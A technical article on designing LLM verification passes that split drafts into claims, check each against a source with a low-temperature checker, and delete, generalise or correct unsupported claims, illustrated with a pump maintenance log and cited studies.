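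In the largest of these studies, *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) collected over 110,000 scores that 12 models gave to student essays. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on the same essays. The models' average strictness hardly changed between T = 0 and T = 0.7, and averaging repeated scores made them more stable but not more accurate. A checker that is too lenient at a moderate temperature will probably be just as lenient at zero.

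Some inconsistency doesn't come from sampling. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured the instability of a judge's preference between two answers. On the harder of two test sets, Qwen3-4B's instability score was 0.38 at every temperature from 0.1 to 0.9. Yagubyan found that rewording the judge's prompt without changing its meaning reversed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested, so a verdict at T = 0 is repeatable only for a particular wording of the prompt.

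### One verdict, a vote or a share of votes

A verification pass can use one verdict at T = 0, a majority vote over several verdicts at a higher temperature, or the share of those verdicts that are "supported". The table compares these options for claims that the checker would pass at different rates at T = 1.

| Chance of "supported" at T = 1 | One verdict at T = 0 | Majority of 11 verdicts at T = 1 | Expected share of "supported" verdicts |
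|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | Always supported | Almost always supported | 98% |
| 55% | Always supported | Supported 63% of the time | 55% |
| 45% | Never supported | Supported 37% of the time | 45% |

The single verdict does not distinguish a near-certain claim from a doubtful one, and it gives opposite results for two claims about which the checker is almost equally unsure. The vote is less repeatable and takes 11 times as many calls. As the number of votes grows, the result approaches the checker's verdict at T = 0, so voting on a one-word verdict can only recover the most likely verdict, whether or not it is correct.

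The share of "supported" verdicts across samples preserves the verifier's uncertainty, so a later step can treat a claim at 55% more cautiously than one at 98%. Estimating the share takes a fair number of samples. With 20, the estimate for a 55% claim would typically be off by about 11 points. If the service reports token probabilities and the verdict is the first word of the output, one call is enough, because the probability of "supported" is the share that many samples would approach. When there are only two labels, the probability of the chosen word is enough, and this was the only probability GPT-5.4 returned in the tests by Pawar and colleagues.

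However, the share reflects the model's uncertainty, which is low when an error is stable. Among the near-certain answers that Huang and colleagues studied, agreement between samples distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (scores of 0.54 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance). Those answers came from memory, though, and a checker with a source document has better evidence.

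Sampling can add more if the checker reasons before it gives its verdict. The probability of a verdict v is then a sum over all the lines of reasoning r that could lead to it:

> p(v) = Σᵣ p(r) · p(v | r)

At T = 0, the checker follows only one line of reasoning, which may lead to a minority verdict. Take the claim that "engineers" restarted the pump, when the log mentions only "staff". Suppose the checker reasons at T = 0 that engineers are staff, so the log supports the claim, and this line of reasoning has a probability of 0.3. Several other lines, each less likely but with a combined probability of 0.7, end in "unsupported" because staff need not be engineers. The checker passes the claim every time at T = 0, but a majority vote of 11 samples at T = 1 would reject it 92% of the time.

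The gain from voting depends on the samples containing different reasoning. In Huang and colleagues' test, a vote over ten samples at T = 0.7 removed only 6.8% of one Llama model's near-certain errors. The model had to give only a name, so there was little reasoning to vary. A checker that writes out its reasoning has more to gain from a vote, and it needs a temperature above zero to vary that reasoning.

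### Variation that remains at zero

Setting the temperature to zero does not make a model's output fully repeatable. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on the order of operations, which changes with the hardware and with the other requests a server is processing. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too. A one-word verdict is most likely to change between runs when the checker is nearly undecided.

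In the document study, the fabrication rate of Qwen3 235B at T = 0 was 24.0% on one server and 21.6% on another of the same type. Sunkavalli found that sampling temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the run-to-run variation, depending on the judge, so for some models much of the variation remained at T = 0. Some verdicts in Yagubyan's experiment also changed at T = 0, but this may be because the order of the two answers was random in each trial and GPT-4o-mini tended to favour the first.

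Hosted models also change over time. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer model versions, and the average score shifted in every pair, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Consistent verdicts from a checker therefore require the same model version as well as the same temperature.

A checker at T = 0 may also fail to finish. In the document study, models sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. This happened most often at T = 0, where no random choice can break the loop. With 128,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 8B got stuck this way in 14% of its answers at T = 0 and 2% at T = 1. At 32,000 tokens, the repetition almost disappeared in most models. This is therefore mainly a risk for checkers that read very long sources and write out their reasoning.

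### When the temperature is fixed

Users cannot lower the temperature on some of the newest hosted models, such as Claude Fable 5 and kimi-k2.6, but they can on slightly older ones. Sunkavalli ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 at both 0 and 0.7 through Amazon's service, and Yagubyan ran GPT-4.1-mini at 0.

Where the temperature is fixed at 1, a majority vote can replace a low temperature. In Yagubyan's data, 11 verdicts at T = 1 were enough, on average, to match the majority of 50 with 95% probability, and the most variable questions needed 15. That average includes many easy questions. A claim that the checker would pass 55% of the time needs far more votes, and the share of "supported" verdicts is then more informative than the majority verdict. If the service still allows top-p to be set, a value close to zero leaves only the most probable token, which has the same effect as T = 0.

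Clearer instructions can also reduce the randomness, because a checker's verdict is often uncertain when the prompt does not define what counts as support. The "engineers" claim is doubtful only because the prompt does not specify whether a claim may use a narrower word than the source. With that rule added, most lines of reasoning should lead to the same verdict, even at T = 1.

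## How a verification pass checks a draft claim by claim

In a verification pass, a model splits the draft into claims, a checker compares each claim separately with the evidence, and an editor, usually another model call, changes the text where a claim fails.

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split | The draft | A list of claims, each linked to its words in the draft |
| 2. Make each claim readable alone | A claim and the text around it | The same claim, with names in place of "it" and "they" |
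| 3. Choose the evidence | A claim and the source | The passages that bear on the claim |
| 4. Judge | A claim and its passages | A verdict (supported, contradicted or not found) and a quotation |
| 5. Test the quotation | The quotation and the source | Present or absent |
| 6. Edit | The draft, the failed claims and the reasons | An edited draft |
| 7. Check again | The changed sentences and the source | The final text, or another round of editing |

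Step 2 is needed because the checker may receive a claim without the rest of the draft, and a claim like "they restarted it by hand" can't be checked unless it's clear who restarted what. In step 3, the checker can be given the whole source if it is short, but a long source has to be searched. Step 5 doesn't need a model, because ordinary code can check whether one string appears inside another.

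### The pump draft as a list of claims

The draft in the maintenance example was "On 3 March the ageing pump at Station 4 failed for 40 minutes after a power surge. Two engineers restarted it by hand." Splitting this draft carefully gives seven claims.

| Claim | Closest words in the log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The pump at Station 4 failed on 3 March | "On 3 March the pump at Station 4 stopped" | Supported |
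| The failure lasted 40 minutes | "stopped for 40 minutes" | Supported |
| The pump at Station 4 is ageing | None | Not found |
| A power surge preceded the failure | "The cause is not known" | Not found |
| Two people restarted the pump at Station 4 | "Staff restarted it by hand" | Not found |
| Engineers restarted the pump at Station 4 | "Staff restarted it by hand" | Not found |
| The restart was by hand | "Staff restarted it by hand" | Supported |

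The claim about the surge fails under either label, but the choice of label is borderline. "Not found" fits because nothing in the log rules out a surge. A checker could also defend "contradicted" because the draft implies a cause and the log lists the cause as unknown.

The editor receives the four failed claims and returns the cleaned text shown earlier, which ends "Staff restarted it by hand." The editor added the word "staff," so the last step checks the second sentence against the log again and passes it.

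A checker can also look for omissions, such as the log's last sentence, if instructed to. In *StepWrite*, El Alaoui, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that interviews a user by voice and drafts an email from the answers. Its checker reports four types of problem, "missing", "inconsistent", "inaccurate" and "unsupported", and points to the relevant answer for each. Checking for omissions suits an email, which should contain most of what the user said. A summary deliberately leaves out most of its source, so the checker would first need a way to determine which facts are essential.

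### Claims that are too large or too small

If the splitter leaves the draft's first sentence whole, a checker may pass it because the log supports the date, the station and the duration. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes this failure, in which strong evidence for two of three parts can outweigh a contradiction in the third. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found the same pattern in statements that the splitter had left whole. If the checker does reject the sentence, the rejection doesn't identify which words are wrong, so the editor may delete a correct date along with the surge. Even the phrase "failed after a power surge" combines a fact with an invention, so the table lists the failure and the surge in separate rows.

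Splitting a draft too finely loses the connections between facts. Suppose the log also recorded a power surge at another station that morning. The claims "the pump failed" and "there was a power surge" would both pass, but neither tests whether the surge led to the failure, as the draft implies. The table therefore has "a power surge preceded the failure" and not just "there was a power surge".

Very small claims can also contain almost no information. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) split the statement that a book called *The String* is a collection of poetry into pieces such as "String exists". Such a claim passes almost any check but still requires another verification call.

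The splitter can also change a claim while copying it. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a splitter that replaces a wrong birth date with the correct one. The checker then approves the claim while the wrong date stays in the draft. Code can catch many such cases by testing whether every name and number in the claims also appears in the draft.

These faults seem to be fairly rare. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, inspected 120 splits by hand and found problems in 11. Five changed the meaning slightly, three needed further splitting, two left a pronoun unresolved and one produced an uninformative claim. No split added or omitted information, and correcting the faulty ones barely changed the scores.

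### How splitting changes the verdicts

Experiments don't consistently show that smaller claims are easier to judge. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*. They took 399 complex rumours that had spread on Twitter during breaking news, had a model split them into 1,169 parts, and asked annotators to judge each part and mark the news passages that settled it. Qwen3-14B, an open model, then judged whether each rumour was true or false, excluding those that had never been settled. The scores run from 0 to 1 and give true and false rumours equal weight.

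| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| The parts with correct verdicts, and all the evidence after each part | 0.587 |
| The parts with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| The parts with the model's own verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
| The parts with the model's own verdicts, and all the evidence after each part | 0.434 |

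Splitting claims into parts clearly helped only when each part came with its own evidence and the verdicts on the parts were correct. It made results much worse when each part came with all the evidence and some verdicts were wrong. On a second set of claims, for which nobody had matched evidence to the parts, splitting lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

Step 3 deserves as much care as step 1. The checker can read all of a three-sentence log, but with a hundred-page source it should get the passages that bear on the claim being checked, not the same passages for every claim.

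However, Akhter and colleagues scored one overall verdict per rumour, while a verification pass has to identify which words to change. Splitting sentences into claims helps with this even where it doesn't improve accuracy. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy at two to four times the cost, and recommended against splitting. That advice is sound for labelling sentences, but much less so when the verification pass also has to repair them.

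The best claim size also depends on the checker. Lu and colleagues merged single facts into claims of two, four or more and measured each checker's confidence, which closely tracked its accuracy. With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B did best on single facts, while a smaller model trained for fact-checking did best on claims containing four. Both models are weak by current standards, so these sizes may not suit stronger checkers, but a developer can run the same comparison on any checker. The effect of a claim's subject is less predictable. For claims about numbers, *QuanTemp* (2024) attributes a large gain to splitting, whereas *Think Right, Not More* (2025) reports a loss, because some sub-questions concerned side issues and distracted the model from the central fact.

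Some systems check the draft as a whole instead of splitting it into claims. *HalluClean* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) uses four prompts. The first asks the model to plan how to check the text, the second has it carry out the plan step by step, the third asks for a yes-or-no verdict on the whole text, and the fourth has it revise the text using its own analysis. With GPT-3.5, this removed 59.5% of the hallucinations in a set of summaries, compared with 14.5% when the model was only asked to look for them and revise. With the stronger DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 54.5% and 41.0%, so the four prompts helped much less.

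Telling GPT-3.5 that the text was a document and its summary raised its detection score on summaries from 25% to 60%. The planning and reasoning added only six more percentage points. On question answering, the reasoning produced most of the improvement.

Zhao and Zhang's results also show that removing an error is easier than correcting it. On question answering, the GPT-3.5 version of HalluClean removed 72.5% of the hallucinations, according to the model that judged the results, but only 25.5% of the revisions came close to the reference answer. HalluClean uses no outside source, so when the correct answer was not in the input, the model had to supply it from memory.

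### One conversation or separate calls

The simplest verification pass is a few extra lines in the prompt that produces the draft. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a page of advice for users of its Claude models, gives an example in which Claude drafts a press release from product documents, then looks for a direct quotation to support each claim. Claude replaces any claim it can't support with empty square brackets. The brackets are useful because they show a human editor where a claim was removed. The page gives no figures for how well the instruction works.

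Here the writing and checking steps share one prompt, one conversation and one temperature. Writing at a high temperature and checking at a low one requires at least two calls. The second call could continue the same conversation, but the snowballing experiment, in which models rejected most of their own false statements in a new session, is a good reason to start a new one. A fresh context also keeps the draft's other sentences from making the claim being checked seem more plausible.

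A developer can go further and check each claim in a separate call. George and Stuhlmüller tested this with ChatGPT on 4,000 summaries, some of which contained a planted error. With one call per claim, ChatGPT classified 71.2% of the summaries correctly. When it listed and checked all the claims in a single call, it classified 63.3% correctly, about the same as when it reasoned about the summary as a whole. GPT-4 improved very little, from 75.5% when reasoning about the whole summary to 76.2% with the claim-by-claim method. The advantage may therefore be small for current models, at least on short texts. But a model checking a draft with fifty claims in one call has more chances to skip one, and separate calls prevent that.

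When George and Stuhlmüller used their method to repair summaries of academic papers, the average number of reported hallucinations per summary fell from 1.26 to 0.69 for GPT-4 and from 2.32 to 1.43 for Claude 2. A checker of the same kind counted the hallucinations, so these figures leave out any errors that such a checker cannot detect. Even after revision, 40% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one reported hallucination.

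### Why "not found" needs its own label

A checker that can answer only "true" or "false" has no correct label for a claim that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, such as "the pump is ageing". Answering "true" leaves the invention in the draft, while answering "false" may lead the editor to write that the pump is not ageing, which is also invented. A third label for unsupported claims avoids both errors and lets the editor handle these claims differently from those the evidence contradicts.

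Akhter and colleagues argue that an unsure checker also errs more safely by answering "unverified". They compared Qwen3-14B with a much weaker checker that gave this answer for 35% of the parts, against Qwen's 16%. When each part had its own evidence, the weaker checker's verdicts led to almost the same score for whole rumours (0.584, against 0.596 with Qwen's). The weaker checker's results varied a lot between runs, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

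The purpose of the pass determines what happens to a claim with this label. *RAC* (Li and Flanigan, 2025), a system that corrects factual errors using retrieved documents, labels each fact true, false or not mentioned. If the writer already had the documents, the system corrects only the false facts and leaves the rest unchanged. In preliminary tests, deleting the unmentioned facts gave worse results. Li and Flanigan were measuring factuality, and a few search results will not mention every true fact about an actor's life, so deleting unmentioned facts can remove true ones.

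The same rule would keep the pump draft's claims about the ageing pump and the two engineers, and probably the one about the surge, because nothing in the log directly contradicts them. If the pass is meant to keep a draft faithful to a closed source, it has to treat "not found" as a failure.

### What a quotation proves

A checker that must quote its evidence has to find a passage before it can return "supported". The quotation also lets a human reviewer confirm the verdict in seconds. This works only if the quoted words appear in the source and support the claim.

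Code can test the first condition, but searching for the exact string is too strict. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) ran such a search on 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals and found 90% of them word for word. Some of the rest failed only because the database stored quotation marks with an extra backslash. The model used for *GRACE* (2026), a set of questions about Canadian law, often joined the opening of a provision to the relevant sub-paragraph and left out the text between. *GRACE* therefore checks first for an exact match, then for a match that ignores spacing, formatting and punctuation, and then for whether the quotation's separate fragments all occur in the act. It discards the question if all three checks fail.

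Loose matching can safely ignore formatting, but if it also ignores differences in wording, it can accept invented quotations. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which compares scientific papers, accepts a quotation when an approximate matching score exceeds 0.6. Under a simpler rule that 60% of the words must match in order, the invented quotation "Two engineers restarted it by hand" would pass as an extract from the pump log, because four of its six words appear there in order.

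Checking the second condition takes judgement. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models use medical guidelines to answer 222 clinical questions and attach a verbatim quotation to every claim. Another model judged whether the quotations alone fully supported each claim, and its verdicts agreed closely with two of the researchers' on a sample of 70. When a quotation covered only part of a claim, the judging model searched the guideline sections again for the missing evidence. The percentages in the table are shares of all the claims a model made.

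| Model | With a genuine quotation | Fully supported by it | Fully supported after a second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% | 39% |

The larger models almost never invented a quotation, so the string test now catches few of their errors, but it is still useful for small models. The most common fault was a real quotation that supported only part of the claim. One answer from Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, and the quoted passage confirmed the dose but not the week. Less often, a model changed "should" to "must" or applied advice for one group of patients to everyone.

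A pass that deleted every claim without a fully supporting quotation would have removed 63% of what Claude Opus 5 wrote, or 15% after the second search. In this experiment, the writer chose its quotations while answering. A separate checker that looks for evidence for one claim at a time is closer to the second search. Even so, the result strongly supports searching twice before deleting anything and allowing several quotations per claim.

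The prompt can also guard against lenient verdicts. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), which deals with legal citations, the instructions require the checker to confirm that any quoted words appear on the cited page and to distinguish a page that supports the specific claim from one that only covers the same subject.

A checker can't back up a "not found" verdict with a quotation, because it has no passage to quote. Checkers also seem to make many of their mistakes on these verdicts. George and Stuhlmüller inspected about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts and agreed with every "supported" one, but with only 66% of the "unsupported" ones. At that rate, if the editor deleted every flagged claim, about a third of the deletions would be mistakes. The string test doesn't catch these errors, so any extra effort should go into the failed claims.

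### Editing without adding anything

The editor can delete a failed claim, soften it, generalize it or correct it. The editor is also a model writing new text, so it can invent details just as the writer did. Li and Flanigan found that having the model correct every statement, including the true ones, introduced new errors when most of the draft was already right, so their system first picks out the false facts.

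*SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (Hasan, Anik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes fact-checking articles from a set of documents. The system instructs its editor to keep well-supported sentences as they are, add no claims that go beyond the evidence, and cite only sources from a given list. If a revision is too short, too long or without citations, the system discards it and keeps the draft. A small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another then checks the citations, adding missing ones where a source supports the sentence and removing redundant ones.

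On 1,158 test cases, the evidence cited for a sentence fully supported it 34% of the time, compared with 24% for a baseline system. The higher figure is still modest, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the checking from that of the earlier retrieval and planning. The system's articles also matched professionally written ones less closely than the baseline's did. The writer ran at a temperature of 0.2 and the editor at 0.15, so the system doesn't test low-temperature checking of a high-temperature draft.

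To save calls, Hasan and colleagues run the editor only if a draft has fewer than three citations, relies on a single source, or contains a substantial factual sentence with no citation. A well-cited draft with a false sentence therefore skips this step. *Compile, Don't Memorize* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes small programs to test a draft against the rules in a long document. It calls the editor only if the programs find at least two violations, because a single one might be a false alarm. That threshold makes sense for formatting rules, but in a factual check it would let a draft with one false claim through.

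The editor may add facts even when instructed not to, so the edited sentences also need to be checked. El Alaoui and colleagues repeat the cycle of checking and editing until the checker reports no problems, with a default limit of ten rounds. Without a limit, a checker that wrongly rejects a claim could keep the cycle running indefinitely.

### Calls and delay

The number of calls depends mainly on whether the checker takes the claims one at a time.

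| System | Work after the draft |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | No extra call, because the check is part of the writer's prompt |
| Zhao and Zhang | Three calls, and a fourth if the text fails |
| George and Stuhlmüller | One call per cited sentence, and one to revise |
| Li and Flanigan | One round of splitting, checking, correcting and revising |
| Hasan and colleagues | At most one editing call, and a small model for the citations |
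| El Alaoui and colleagues | Up to ten rounds of checking and editing |

Suppose a draft has 30 claims, the source is 5,000 tokens long and each call takes three seconds. Checking each claim in its own call means processing 150,000 tokens of source text, compared with 5,000 for checking them all in a single call. Selecting passages for each claim reduces the number of tokens and, if the selection is good, also improves the verdicts. The split, the 30 checks and the edit take 96 seconds if they run one after another. The checks don't depend on each other, so running them at the same time shortens the whole pass to about nine seconds, plus a few more to check the edits.

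Reported delays are similar in size. In El Alaoui and colleagues' tests, checking and editing added no more than seven seconds to short drafts. Searching for evidence can take longer than judging it. Li and Flanigan's method searches once for the whole draft, while an earlier method they compared it with runs three searches per sentence, or 30 for a ten-sentence draft. Their method was up to 40 times faster than earlier correction methods and used up to seven times fewer tokens, with similar or better accuracy.

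## Deleting, hedging, generalising or correcting a failed claim

The editor can delete the words that carry a failed claim, hedge the claim by marking it as doubtful, generalise it by making it less specific, or correct it to say what the evidence supports. The table applies each action to the failed claims in the pump draft.

| Failed detail | Delete | Hedge | Generalize | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
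| "ageing" | "the pump" | "the possibly ageing pump" | No informative broader version has support | The log has nothing to put in its place |
| "after a power surge" | "failed for 40 minutes" | "possibly after a power surge" | "after an electrical fault" is still unsupported | "for an unknown reason" |
| "Two engineers" | "The restart was by hand" | "Two people, probably engineers, restarted it" | "Staff restarted it by hand" | "Staff", the log's own word |

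The cleaned text shown earlier deletes "ageing" and the claim about the surge, and it generalises "two engineers" to "staff". Correcting the surge claim would arguably be better than deleting it, because the correction would restore the information in the log that the cause is unknown.

Hedging is the worst choice for all three details. "Possibly after a power surge" implies that someone has a reason to suspect a surge, and the log contains none. The hedged claim is as unsupported as the original, so a strict checker should reject it too. The hedge would be right if the log read "Staff suspect a power surge", because the doubt would then come from the log.

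The right action depends on what the evidence contains. If the source contradicts a claim, it usually also contains the right value, so the editor can correct the claim. For example, if the draft gives the length of the pump stoppage as 14 minutes and the source gives 40, the editor would change the number to 40. If the source lacks the detail but supports a broader version, the editor can generalise the claim to keep the supported part. If no supported version is worth keeping, as with "ageing", the editor can delete the claim. Hedging suits claims for which the evidence is itself uncertain. It is also useful when there is no source and the checker relies on its own memory, because a doubtful claim may then well be true.

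### Correcting a claim without rewriting the text

An early comparison shows how much of a text an editor can destroy while making it better supported. In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) had a language model write questions about a draft and search the web for a passage that answered each one. The model then compared the draft's answer with the passage's and edited the draft only if they disagreed. The system rejected any edit that changed more than 50 characters or half of the text.

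The researchers compared this system with EFEC, an older correction model trained on Wikipedia passages, and gave both the same evidence. Annotators judged what share of the sentences the evidence fully supported, and whether each edited text fully preserved the original's intent.

| Type of text | Supported before editing | Supported after RARR | Supported after EFEC | Intent kept by RARR | Intent kept by EFEC |
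|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to factual questions | 35.4% | 43.4% | 48.3% | 90% | 16% |
| Reasoning towards a yes-or-no answer | 24.5% | 31.5% | 51.7% | 93% | 6% |
| Replies in a conversation | 13.2% | 28.3% | 48.7% | 96% | 40% |

On the factual questions, from the Natural Questions collection, support rose by 8.0 percentage points with RARR and 12.9 with EFEC. Much of EFEC's advantage came from cutting text. It often reduced a whole passage to one sentence or dropped the later sentences, probably because its training data contained only single sentences. One draft named the head of an Indian pay commission and said the commission was created in 2014 and reported in 2016. RARR correctly changed the second date to 2015. EFEC kept only the statement that the commission was created in 2014. That statement is fully supported, so the two edits would score equally on support alone.

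RARR scores highly for intent, but it tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence, and more than half of the sentences in its edited answers still lacked full support. The researchers showed that much better results were possible by editing 30 of the answers by hand until everything in them had support. These texts still scored 88% on a measure of how much of the original survives.

Correction also depends on finding the right evidence. One draft correctly stated that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC, but the search returned a page about reruns on MeTV, and RARR changed NBC to MeTV. The comparison step prevented some errors of this kind. Without it, RARR rewrote a sentence about how a starfish had reached the Great Barrier Reef, based on a general passage about ships' ballast water spreading marine species. The passage did not mention the starfish. If a checker labels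 such evidence "not found", the editor has no reason to make a correction.

### Generalizing with a ladder of claims

The Selective Abstraction method makes doubtful claims less specific instead of deleting them. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes a version that works claim by claim.

1. The model writes an answer.
2. The same model, in a new session, splits the answer into claims that each state one fact about one person or thing.
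3. The model rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100.
4. For every claim rated below a chosen threshold, the model writes a ladder of less specific versions. Each version must follow from the one before it, and the last step is to drop the claim.
5. The model rates each version, using the original claim's rating as a starting point.
6. The system picks the most specific version rated above the threshold. If there is none, it drops the claim.
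7. The model turns the selected claims into a coherent text without adding anything.

Marie Curie's birthplace can be stated with decreasing precision as Warsaw, Poland or Europe. Suppose the model rates these versions at 70, 88 and 97. With a threshold of 85, the final text gives her birthplace as Poland, and with a threshold of 95, as Europe. Deleting the failed claim would remove her birthplace in both cases.

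To compare the two approaches fairly, Goren and colleagues needed to measure how much information a vaguer claim retains. Their measure depends on how far a claim narrows down the possibilities. If N is the number of entities of the relevant type and N(c) is the number that fit claim c, the information in the claim is

> I(c) = 1 − log N(c) / log N

Wikidata, a public database of facts, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" scores 1 − log 20,313 / log 12,352,844, or about 0.39, and "born in England" scores about 0.28. Replacing London with England therefore keeps roughly 70% of the claim's information, while deleting the claim keeps none. A claim that fits everyone, such as "is a person", scores 0. Coverage is the edited text's total score divided by the original's.

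The measure gives rarer information a higher score, so an obscure prize can count for more than a person's profession, regardless of which the reader cares about. It also depends on how complete Wikidata is. When a model with web access estimated the same counts for 500 claims, its scores correlated fairly well with the Wikidata ones (0.75) but differed by 0.135 on average, more than the gap between the scores for London and England.

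#### How it compared with deletion and self-revision

The researchers tested GPT-5.2 and four open models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions on other subjects. They defined risk as the share of claims in the final text that a model-based fact-checker could not support from Wikipedia. Raising the threshold lowers both risk and coverage, so each method has a curve of risk against coverage, and a smaller area under it is better.

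Selective Abstraction reduced this area by an average of 20.7% for the biographies and 13.2% for the other questions, compared with deleting every claim below the threshold. It did better with all five models, by 10% to 36%. When the researchers used token probabilities as one model's confidence score instead of asking it for a rating, the area still shrank by 27%.

Part of the gain may be arithmetic, because risk is the share of claims that are false. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, and the model doubts three and is confidently wrong about two others. Deleting the doubtful claims leaves two errors in seven claims, a risk of 29%. Replacing them with vaguer true claims leaves the same two errors in ten claims, a risk of 20%. The second text gives the reader more true information but just as many false statements.

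Most of the other methods compared produce one edited text instead of a curve. The table shows how many percentage points higher their risk was than Selective Abstraction's at the same coverage, averaged over the five models.

| Alternative | Biographies | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model revises its whole answer once | 11.2 | 4.5 |
| The model revises it twice | 20.2 | 17.7 |
| The model revises it four times | 19.5 | 18.5 |
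| Chain-of-verification | 15.6 | 20.6 |
| The model merges five sampled answers | 16.2 | 26.1 |
| The prompt asks for a level of detail that fits the model's uncertainty | 12.0 | 9.6 |

In chain-of-verification, the model writes questions that test its draft, answers them and revises the draft accordingly. It trailed Selective Abstraction by less than one point on the biographies with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, but by almost 40 points on the other questions with GPT-5.2. Repeated revision trailed Selective Abstraction by more than a single revision did, which suggests that the extra rounds removed a lot of correct information along with the errors.

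The closest competitor also worked claim by claim, but it let the model rewrite each doubtful claim freely, without a ladder. Selective Abstraction's area under the curve was only 7% smaller than the competitor's for the biographies and 8% smaller for the other questions, so a developer who wants a simpler verification pass could reasonably leave out the ladder.

#### When vagueness costs too much

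A high threshold can remove most of a text's information. In a biography of the film director George Cukor by gpt-oss-20b, a threshold of 98 reduced the risk from 70% to 17% but kept only 18% of the information. One surviving sentence was "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult."

Goren and colleagues also tested whether the edited answers were more useful. Model judges, who could look up facts, compared 100 pairs of edited and unedited answers without knowing which were edited. For the four open models, the judges preferred the edited answer in 55 of 80 pairs and the unedited one in 9. For GPT-5.2, they preferred the unedited answer in 12 of 20 pairs and the edited one in 3. In many of the pairs where the judges preferred the unedited answer, both versions were about equally accurate and the unedited one had more detail. Twenty pairs is a small sample, but GPT-5.2 is the closest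 of the five to current models, so a strong model probably needs only a few of its claims generalized.

The method is also slow. The average biography contained about 50 claims, and ladders had four or five versions. On ten biographies, gpt-oss-120b took 281 seconds on average with the method and 109 without it, even though the ladders were written in parallel.

In these experiments the model judged its claims from memory, using the same sampling settings as for the first draft. The results are therefore evidence about how to handle a doubtful claim, but not about low-temperature checking. With a source document, the checker could compare each version of a claim against the source, and the editor could keep the most specific version that passes. In the pump example, "two engineers" and "engineers" would fail and "staff" would pass.

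### Damage to the surrounding text

Deleting a failed claim can leave the rest of the sentence false, even though deletion looks like the safest action because it adds no words. Suppose a log records that a pump ran all week apart from a stop on Wednesday, and the draft says "The pump ran all week apart from a stop on Tuesday." If the editor deletes the phrase about the stop, the remaining sentence, "The pump ran all week", is still false. Correcting the day fixes the sentence, and generalizing to "apart from one stop" also makes it true, though less specific. Words such as "except", "nearly", "only" and "if" need the same care, because the rest of the sentence may be true only with them.

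Deleting a sentence can also remove context that a later sentence needs. If a draft introduces a power surge and continues "It also damaged the control panel", deleting the first sentence makes "it" refer to something else, perhaps the pump. Correcting a claim can leave behind a conclusion that no longer follows from it. One text in Gao and colleagues' tests included the argument that Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand and therefore needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number of fingers to four but left the conclusion unchanged.

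Generalizing a failed claim seems to rarely make another claim unclear. Goren and colleagues examined 619 claims from ten biographies and found 114 links in which one claim needed another to be understood. At one threshold, 15 of these links joined an unchanged claim to one that the system had generalized or dropped, but the unchanged claim became unclear in only four. Plain deletion would probably break more links, because it leaves nothing in the claim's place.

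True sentences can also mislead when the sentences around them are deleted. In another of Goren and colleagues' examples, a draft falsely credited the American football player Darrius Heyward-Bey with the Biletnikoff Award, a prize for college receivers. At a threshold of 99, the edited text no longer stated that he had won the award, but still mentioned it and added that it "highlights the level of competition he faced". A reader might well conclude that he did win it, since a biography would otherwise have little reason to mention it.

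A checker that looks at one claim at a time will miss a misleading impression left by an edit, since every remaining claim may be true. The final check should therefore cover the sentences around each edit and assess what a reader would now conclude from them. If a person will review the text, a visible gap like the empty brackets in Anthropic's example is safer than a seamless deletion.

The last step of Selective Abstraction, in which a model turns the selected claims into a text, is less risky. Model judges compared about 24,000 selected claims with the finished texts and found 95.6% fully preserved, 2.1% missing and 0.2% distorted.

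### Whether a hedge carries information

The strongest argument for hedging applies to answers from memory. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. They gave it a realistic ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, scored at 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct ones. At 0.85, about the best score that published tests report for factual questions, it still lost around 28%. A model that hedged its doubtful answers instead could keep all the correct ones.

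Yona and colleagues define a hallucination as a confident error, so an honestly hedged wrong answer does not count. Under this definition, "possibly after a power surge" would be acceptable if the model was unsure. This makes sense for questions the model must answer from memory, and the paper explicitly excludes texts that contradict a source. In a report based on a maintenance log, the model's uncertainty is irrelevant because readers want to know what the log supports.

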